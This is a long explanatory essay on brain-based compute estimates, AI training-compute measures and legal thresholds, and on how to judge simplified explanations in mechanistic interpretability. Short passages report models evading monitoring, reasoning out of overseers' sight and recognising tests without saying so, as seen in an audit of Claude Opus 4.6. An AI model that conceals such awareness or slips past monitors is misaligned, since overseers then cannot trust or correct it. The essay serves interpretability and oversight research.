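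The argument's other weakness is that it compares two neurons that both redo all their sums at every time step, whereas the synapse budget counts only the spikes that arrive. A neuron whose 1,000 inputs each fire once a second receives about one spike per millisecond, so its synapses need 1,000 FLOP/s. If it has 100 branches that must each recompute their rule every millisecond, the branches need 1.1 million FLOP/s, over a thousand times as much. Across the brain, the branches would need 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, roughly the top of Carlsmith's range. Paul Christiano suggested that a program could instead collect inputs over many steps and then compute the neuron's spikes for the whole period at once. That should be easiest for neurons whose branches interact little.

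Having little information going in and out of a cell does not by itself limit the computation in between, although some experts also used this argument to claim that neurons are simple. Carlsmith's counterexample is RSA-240, a number that takes only about 800 bits to write down, far fewer than the 10,000 to 100,000 bits a neuron may receive each second. Finding its two prime factors still took the equivalent of one processor core running for about 900 years.

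Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count but reaches a lower figure, using 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spike arrivals a second at one FLOP each, partly because one plausible account of dendritic spikes reduces them to a few AND and OR operations. Byrnes then argues that a programmer who understood the brain's learning methods could write them directly for a computer, which might reduce the computation by another factor of 100. In Byrnes's view, this makes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper limit for human-level AI. That limit is 20 million times lower than the figure from Beniaguev's network.

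Byrnes bases the factor of 100 on the calculator comparison and offers no calculation to support it. Chess shows that savings can be at least that large for some tasks. By Byrnes's estimate, a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play better than any human, while a honeybee has around a billion synapses. But chess is a narrow task, and the savings across everything a person does could be much smaller.

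Byrnes compared the 10¹⁴ figure with the RTX 4090, a 2022 gaming graphics card that performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. In 2023 Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one such card would eventually be enough to run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. The argument also needed a person's memories to fit on the card. Byrnes later raised the upper limit on incompressible memories from 10 gigabytes to 100, after a reader mentioned Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised 9,000 books. That is more than the card can hold, which weakens this part of the argument, but Byrnes kept the 75% estimate.

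### Brain estimates in AI forecasts

Moravec used his retina figure to forecast when computers would match people. He expected supercomputers to reach the brain's level by about 2010 and personal computers by about 2030. Hardware improved faster than he forecast. A supercomputer passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008, ten times his figure for the brain, and gaming cards came close to his figure in 2022. Human-level AI did not appear in 2010, because nobody had suitable software or the computation to train it. Training one image network that Carlsmith mentions took about a billion times as many FLOPs as using it to classify one picture.

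Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to fix this problem in a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", which used brains to estimate the computation needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The lowest anchor was the computation a brain performs in a human lifetime. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that is 10²⁴ FLOPs. The highest was the computation performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, roughly 10⁴¹ FLOPs. Other anchors fell in between and assumed models about as large as a brain that learn as slowly as artificial networks do. Cotra weighted the anchors, allowed for cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms, and got a median date of around 2050 for transformative AI.

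In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky called this kind of forecast a trick that never works. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other uses. He noted that a brain runs on about 20 watts, and that nobody would forecast AI by asking when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. On his view, the required computation falls as researchers learn more, so a fixed estimate can't predict when human-level AI will arrive. Byrnes quotes him as saying that he would not be surprised if people eventually found a way to run human-level AI on a home computer from 1995.

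Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were better at setting bounds than at picking a date. Each anchor is an amount of computation that would probably be enough, so the anchors can be used to estimate a time by which transformative AI is likely, though it could come much sooner. This is a fair use of an upper limit, but readers mostly remembered the median, which comes from treating several upper limits as estimates of the computation required.

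The median now looks decades too late. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the present acceleration compounds. Her evidence is an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at which AI has doubled the pace of progress, compared with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has probably already crossed that threshold.

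The companies have achieved this with far less computation than most of the anchors. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ FLOPs, at most about 100 times the lifetime anchor. But the anchors are based on 2020 methods, which have since improved. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that efficiency gains cut the computation needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. At that rate, after six years of progress, 10²⁶ FLOPs is equivalent to about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOPs with 2020 methods. Cotra had assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the requirement only every two or three years, which gives a factor of 4 to 8 over six years instead of about 47,000.

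Yudkowsky was therefore right that knowledge would change the requirement faster than the forecast allowed. But his argument did not supply a better number, and Cotra's assumption that training computation would matter a great deal has held up. The lifetime anchor came closest to the raw computation in recent models, but that could be a coincidence, because human lifetimes and training runs differ greatly in data and method. Byrnes also points out that raising a person for 20 years takes only about 20 times the computation of one year of adult work, a far lower ratio of training to use than current AI systems have.

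### Parameters and training compute as measures of AI

Parameter counts and training compute are easy to compare across AI systems, and people use them to guess what a model can do, much as they use neuron and synapse counts for brains. Companies keep both figures secret, so outsiders usually have to infer them. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released Anthropic's data on training, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of the models trained with under 10²⁶ FLOPs set new performance records. The FLOP total also includes reinforcement learning after the main training, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*.

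The disclosure exposed errors in outside estimates. A common rule is

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens,

which is two FLOPs per parameter to read a token, tripled for training. "Active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN, had earlier inferred from prices that Anthropic's Opus models had 650 billion active parameters and had trained on 120 tokens for each. The rule then gives 78 trillion tokens and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. After the disclosure, Nesov revised the guesses to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens each, which gives 27 trillion tokens and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOPs.

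Modest changes to two guesses therefore reduce the estimate by a factor of four. Nesov also notes that Anthropic's statement covers "most" of its models, so its largest may have used more compute. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, had already reported that Anthropic did not count Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training it (quoted in Willison, 2025).

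Nesov's revised guess also gives a rough check on the brain figures. A model with 450 billion active parameters uses about 9 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token, so it needs 4.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s to write 50 tokens a second. That is about half of Byrnes's figure and a twentieth of Carlsmith's median, yet such a model does a good deal of skilled work faster than a person can type. If the guess is right, this rate is an upper limit on the computation those tasks require, and it doesn't depend on assumptions about neurons. The limit doesn't apply to tasks such models still do badly, or to learning continuously from experience.

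Counting the parameters would not have shown this. If Nesov is right that the model uses only an eighth of its parameters for each token, it has 3.6 trillion in total, which is 30 to 300 times fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, the average error when a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. It reflects both the amount of computation and the quality of the methods, so it tracks capability more closely than a FLOP count does, but it doesn't reflect anything done after pretraining. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. Comparisons within one company are more reliable, because Anthropic and OpenAI measure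 loss on different text and the index scores come from different test settings.

Computation outside the recorded training run can also make a model more capable. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of this pays for serving customers, but some pays for experiments that find better methods. The next model's FLOP count does not include those experiments, and it would not normally include the computation used to train a larger model whose outputs the next model learned from.

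A FLOP count can also overstate capability if a company trains on poor data, uses outdated methods or adds reinforcement learning that teaches little. Counts can mix operations at different numerical precisions. Nesov expects Nvidia's new Rubin chips to perform 4.4 times as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so switching to 8-bit numbers could raise the FLOP count several times without making the model several times better.

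### Legal thresholds

Laws use training compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks 10²⁶ is too high to be the only test because it can miss capable models. He says an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, fell outside the rules because they relied on that threshold. Anthropic supported 10²⁶ as a starting point for SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects that change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes its training is more efficient.

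Any fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOPs to train in one year would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ the next and under 3 × 10²⁴ the year after, which is below a threshold of 10²⁵.

That calculation probably exaggerates the effect on small training runs. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large runs more than small ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, one method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOPs and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Regulators who applied the frontier gain to small developers would then overestimate what small runs can achieve.

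The same question affects proposals for international agreements. backslashN worries that plans to slow AI by monitoring large computing clusters overestimate how much computation dangerous models need. One such plan would publish new algorithms, on the theory that only monitored clusters could use them. Nesov replies that the computation needed depends on which capabilities are dangerous. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs and newer methods are three times as efficient, reproducing it still takes 10²⁶ FLOPs. Monitoring could then slow AI somewhat, though less with each gain in efficiency.

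### What direct tests add

Tests of what a model can do avoid many of these problems because they measure the combined result of computation, methods and later training. They can also reveal changes that structural measures miss. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and found that the best score on it rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came at about the time companies began training models to reason at length, which a parameter count would not show. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures.

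How fast AI appears to progress depends on the scale used to measure it, however. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as a thermometer does. A ten-point rise on an index may be a small improvement at one level and a large one at another. The order of two models is therefore more reliable than the distance between them, and a claim that progress has doubled needs support from several measures.

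Passing a test shows that a model can solve the problems in it, but a model that fails might succeed with a better prompt, more time or different tools. Once nearly every model passes, the test no longer shows the limits of their abilities. Training compute cannot show what a model can do, but it is available before test results, so a regulator can use it to decide which models to test. With brains, researchers observe the abilities directly and have to work backwards to the computation.

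Anthropic proposes testing a finished model's abilities and whether it can evade monitoring, and assessing how much AI contributes to building new systems. Independent evaluators with access to the companies' internal work would check the results. Radar Digital also reports Kaplan's concern that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may bring its own safety problems. A threshold on computation has the same flaw, because it encourages developers to stay under it by using methods that raise capability without adding to the counted computation.

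## Judging simplified explanations of a trained network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use a network's weights and activations (the numbers its units produce on a given input) to work out how it reaches its answers. Test scores and training compute provide little information about this. A network with billions of weights is too large to read, so researchers usually study a simpler model instead. A smaller model that gives the same answers is enough for compression, but to explain the network, the simpler model must also reach those answers in the same way and keep doing so on inputs nobody has tried.

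*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method as splitting the network into parts, proposing a role for each part, and checking the proposals. Errors can enter at every stage, but errors in the split are the easiest to overlook because the later stages examine the parts rather than the network.

### What researchers put in the network's place

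The simplest substitute is a reduced representation. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers collect these lists for many inputs, find the few directions along which they vary most, and discard the rest. If they keep only two or three directions, they can plot the tokens and look for patterns.

A sparse autoencoder does the opposite and replaces the list x with a much longer one, f, in which almost every entry is zero:

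f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

Training adjusts the weights W and biases b so that x̂ stays close to x while few entries of f are active. Each entry is called a feature, and researchers name it by looking at the text that activates it. The method assumes superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. The difference between x and x̂ is what the dictionary of features fails to capture. When Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced x with x̂ in GPT-4 in 2024, using a dictionary of 16 million features, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute.

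A dictionary that is easier for a person to follow may take more computation to run than the part of the network it replaces. For a layer 4,000 numbers wide, computing a million features takes 4 billion multiplications per token, about 30 times as many as an ordinary feed-forward block of that width.

Replacement models imitate a network's processing as well as its activations. In its circuit-tracing work of March 2025, Anthropic trained sparse features that take the input of each feed-forward block and predict the outputs of that block and later ones. When these features replaced the blocks in an 18-layer model, it predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts.

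To explain the model's answer to a single prompt, the researchers then built a version specific to that prompt. They copied the original model's attention patterns and, at each step, added a correction for the error the features had left. This version matches the original exactly, but only because of the corrections. Each feature's direct effect on the next becomes a simple product, so researchers can trace the path from the prompt to the answer. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the path ran through features for Texas. When they swapped in features for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. They judged that the method gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

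Other researchers decompose the weights instead of the activations. They look for simple components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input. Together the components reproduce the network exactly, but the result becomes approximate when researchers leave out those that seem inactive. The first demonstrations, in 2025, used tiny networks whose correct decomposition the researchers already knew.

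### Bracket sequences

A simplified model can match a network almost perfectly on familiar inputs and still misrepresent it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers that learned to close brackets. In a sequence such as `( [ ] { }`, the next closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, which here is the round one. They trained two-layer networks on 200,000 sequences drawn from 20 kinds of bracket nested up to 10 deep, and scored the networks only on closing brackets that came at least 10 positions after their opening brackets.

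The trained networks were perfect on new bracket sequences whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training. They were almost perfect on new patterns, and about 75% accurate on sequences nested more deeply than any in training. Their method resembled one that people had written by hand. The first layer computed how deeply nested each position was, and the second found the latest unmatched bracket at the right depth.

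The second layer uses attention to search. Each position produces a query, which is compared with the keys produced by the positions that position can look back to. The layer takes most of its information from the positions whose keys best match the query. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three ways. One version kept only the directions along which keys and queries varied most in 1,000 training sequences. Another sorted the same keys and queries into clusters and replaced each with the centre of its cluster. The third left the keys and queries unchanged but made each position attend only to its best match.

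With keys and queries reduced to four dimensions, the simplified network almost always made the same prediction as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns its predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were still almost perfect. A version simplified by clustering also matched the original on familiar patterns but not on new ones. Anyone studying either simplified version would have concluded that the original network generalised worse than it did.

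The single-best-match version erred in the other direction by being slightly more accurate than the network on deeper nesting, though it stayed faithful on new patterns. The network sometimes identified the right bracket but then went wrong because it also attended to others, and the simplification removed that flaw. A simplification could therefore pass one test on unfamiliar inputs and fail another.

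This happens partly because the directions with the most variation need not be the most useful. Suppose one feature varies between −10 and 10 and another between −1 and 1. The second accounts for about 1% of the variance, so a reduction that keeps 99% can delete it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network trained to report an easy feature and a hard one. With two dimensions kept, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the hard one until at least four were kept.

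Simplifying the bracket networks seems to have removed fine detail of this kind. Friedman and colleagues found that the simplified versions kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. That is enough to identify the depth in a sequence nested only two deep, but it doesn't distinguish depth 3 from depth 5 in a deeper one. Even with eight dimensions kept, the simplified network did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

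They then repeated the test on networks trained to predict the next character of Java code, simplifying one attention head (a separate unit of the attention part) at a time. The simplified versions agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. Agreement was not lower on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because the surrounding code often shows which bracket comes next. The gap between languages was largest when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head that copied such names reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on other languages.

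These networks are tiny by current standards, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger errors. Fitting the simplification to a wider range of inputs might shrink the gap, but researchers can only include the kinds they think of. Neuroscientists had the same problem with the retina, which they long studied using bars and grids. Some retinal cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background, and experiments with those patterns could not have revealed this.

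### Explanations that fit too easily

Some methods produce convincing explanations even of networks that have learned nothing. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found features about as easy to describe as those of trained transformers. The features also received similar automated scores, which measure how well one language model can predict when a feature is active from a description written by another. Some features of trained transformers clearly come from learning, but average scores do not distinguish them from the rest.

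This result makes sense because text has plenty of structure before any network processes it. A random network turns the word "Colorado" into a similar list of numbers each time the word appears, and an autoencoder can assign a feature to that list. The description "active on the word Colorado" would then predict the feature almost perfectly, but it would be true of the text and show nothing about the network's computation. A high score is informative only if it exceeds the score that the same procedure gets on a copy of the network with random weights.

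Two explanations can also fit one network equally well. Take a network with inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂.

The output is the XOR of a and b. In a logical explanation, h₁ detects that at least one input is on, h₂ detects that both are, and the output means "one but not both". In an arithmetical explanation, h₁ counts the ones, h₂ is the carry, and the output is the last binary digit of the sum. Both explanations are right for all four possible inputs.

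An intervention can distinguish the two explanations. With inputs 0 and 1, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0. Suppose an experimenter changes h₁ to 2, its value for inputs 1 and 1. At least one input was on in both cases, so the logical explanation predicts that the output will stay at 1. The arithmetical explanation correctly predicts 2 − 0 = 2. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues listed every candidate explanation of small networks that compute logical functions. They found that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several different circuits within a network could reproduce its behaviour. Different lobster circuits can likewise produce the same rhythm.

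Interventions settle such cases only if the explanation specifies in advance which numbers in the network represent which of its variables. Researchers often train a function to find this mapping, and most require the function to be linear. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, and under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm. They also tested language models with random weights on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". These models cannot do the task, but with a flexible enough mapping, the explanation predicted the effects of interventions with 100% accuracy. The accuracy came from the mapping, which did the computation that the explanation attributed to the network.

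Changing a model's behaviour by pushing its activations along a direction does not show that the direction represents a concept the model uses. Many researchers assume that a direction in a layer's activations stands for a concept, and that moving further along it means more of the concept. But Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that produced four different behaviours when added to a model's activations at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of directions that each produced one behaviour and together produced an unrelated one. These directions came from a training search, so the experiment does not show that they are common.

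### Whether neurons are messy or clean

Sparse dictionaries became popular largely because individual neurons, the hidden units of a network's feed-forward blocks, seemed impossible to interpret. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and reported that the median neuron of a small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. That same year, OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons in a language model were interpretable by its most generous measure.

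Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reached a very different conclusion in October 2026. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In the open language model Qwen3-32B, an estimated 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and researchers did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

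According to Cammarata, most of the apparent mixing comes from neurons that start with one meaning and spread to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Other cases come from poor tools. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated jobs because it also fired when the next word was "boat", and the tool looked only at earlier words. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what one counts as a single thing.

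The estimate mainly shows that a person or an AI agent can often find a phrase that describes what makes a neuron fire. The network would compute the same outputs whether or not anyone could find such phrases, so evidence about its computation has to come from changing the neurons and observing the effects.

Goodfire's companion paper does some of this. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a model that sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward blocks, which are called experts. They set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero for each token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

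- A model that read a description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Activity simulated from the description repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that such a simulation could have repaired. This applies only to the neuron's strong activations.
- A model could use the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

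The 95% result is the weakest of these, because random text is easy to rule out. For a neuron that detects Colorado, the vague description "American places" would do almost as well as the exact one. The 73% result is stronger evidence, because it measures the effect on what the model does next. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons mix unrelated meanings.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) questions how far the sparsity result extends, applying the 2.9% allowance to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An explanation of one prediction would then involve more parts as models grow, even though each part might be easy to describe. For the model Goodfire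 tested, the share needed was 12% when all the active neurons were ranked together, including a block that every token uses and that Goodfire had left intact.

inneratom-ai also found that much of the apparent tidiness of expert neurons, in two other models, came from the sorting of tokens between experts. When a standard clustering method sorted the tokens instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. This is another case where a baseline changes the meaning of a result, although the same may not be true of Goodfire's model, which relies less on the token itself when choosing an expert.

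Sparse activity also saves less arithmetic than it seems to. In these models, a feed-forward block multiplies by three matrices of equal size. Two calculate the neurons' activations, and the third turns the activations into an output. All the activations have to be calculated to find out which are weak, so ignoring 92.2% of them saves at most 92.2% of the third matrix's multiplications, or about 31% of the block's. Saving more would require a way to predict which neurons will be strongly active that takes little computation.

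In Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (November 2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model pushed the output towards "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, so the neuron looks incoherent by the older measure of what makes it fire, but its effect on the output is the same each time.

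Shone and Dunlap tested their account by switching neurons off and by moving the neurons' outputs to other layers, where most outputs kept roughly the same meaning. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented related concepts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and traced circuits through the neurons directly.

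The old and new findings are mostly compatible. A neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text across a corpus and still do one identifiable thing on any particular token. If so, there is often no need to replace neurons with a dictionary, and skipping that step removes one source of error. But testing mostly on ordinary text leaves the weakness that Friedman's group exposed. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replied to Goodfire that researchers originally wanted to reverse-engineer models to anticipate their behaviour in untested situations.

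### Useful tools without a complete account

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break models into understandable parts and describe how the parts produce behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now concentrates on safety work likely to be useful within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving easier. Lindsey adds that the team needs results soon because newer models do more reasoning without writing it down, so people who read the written reasoning may miss more. Investigators also need to know what a model was representing internally when it misbehaved.

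Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues describe it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems and measuring progress on them.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one tool of the newer kind. One language model turns a list of activations into a written description, a second tries to rebuild the list from the description, and both learn from the error. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

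This is also a simplified substitute for the original model, with text as the bottleneck, and training does not directly reward true descriptions. The two models could in principle develop wording that rebuilds the activations but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked the audit's findings with independent methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this type, but the tools are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

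Neurons can be useful in the same limited way. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what they respond to and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped auditors find hidden behaviours in altered models. For uses like these, a tool has to be right often enough on one question, and researchers can measure how often it is right. Showing that a model has no hidden behaviour would require a nearly complete account of the model.

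### Checks for a reader

Anyone judging an explanation of this kind should first find out how much of the network's behaviour the simplified model reproduces without added corrections. Even a small percentage increase in loss can be significant. In a formula that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a model's loss is proportional to its number of parameters raised to the power −0.076. If that held for today's models, a 2.9% rise in loss would be like making the network about 30% smaller.

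The simplified model should then match the original network on inputs unlike those used to build it, and the researchers should have chosen these test inputs before seeing the results. It is a bad sign if the simplified model does either better or worse than the original. The bracket networks show why one test set of unfamiliar inputs is not enough.

The explanation should also predict what happens when an experimenter changes something inside the network, including changes that should have no effect. Researchers need to decide which activations correspond to which parts of the explanation before the test, or at least keep that mapping simple and fit it on separate data. A correct prediction is stronger evidence if rival explanations predicted a different result, as in the XOR network.

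The whole procedure should fail on a copy of the network with random weights. If it produces equally tidy features or equally accurate predictions there, those results come from the text, the mapping or the scoring. If it partly succeeds on the random copy, that performance is the baseline for judging the result on the trained network.

Finally, what might be in the unexplained remainder matters more than its size. Suppose an explanation accounts for 99% of a model's predictions, and a dangerous behaviour appears in one prediction out of 10,000. The unexplained 1% is a hundred times larger than the behaviour and could contain all of it. As with compressed networks, the reader should look at the errors on rare inputs separately.
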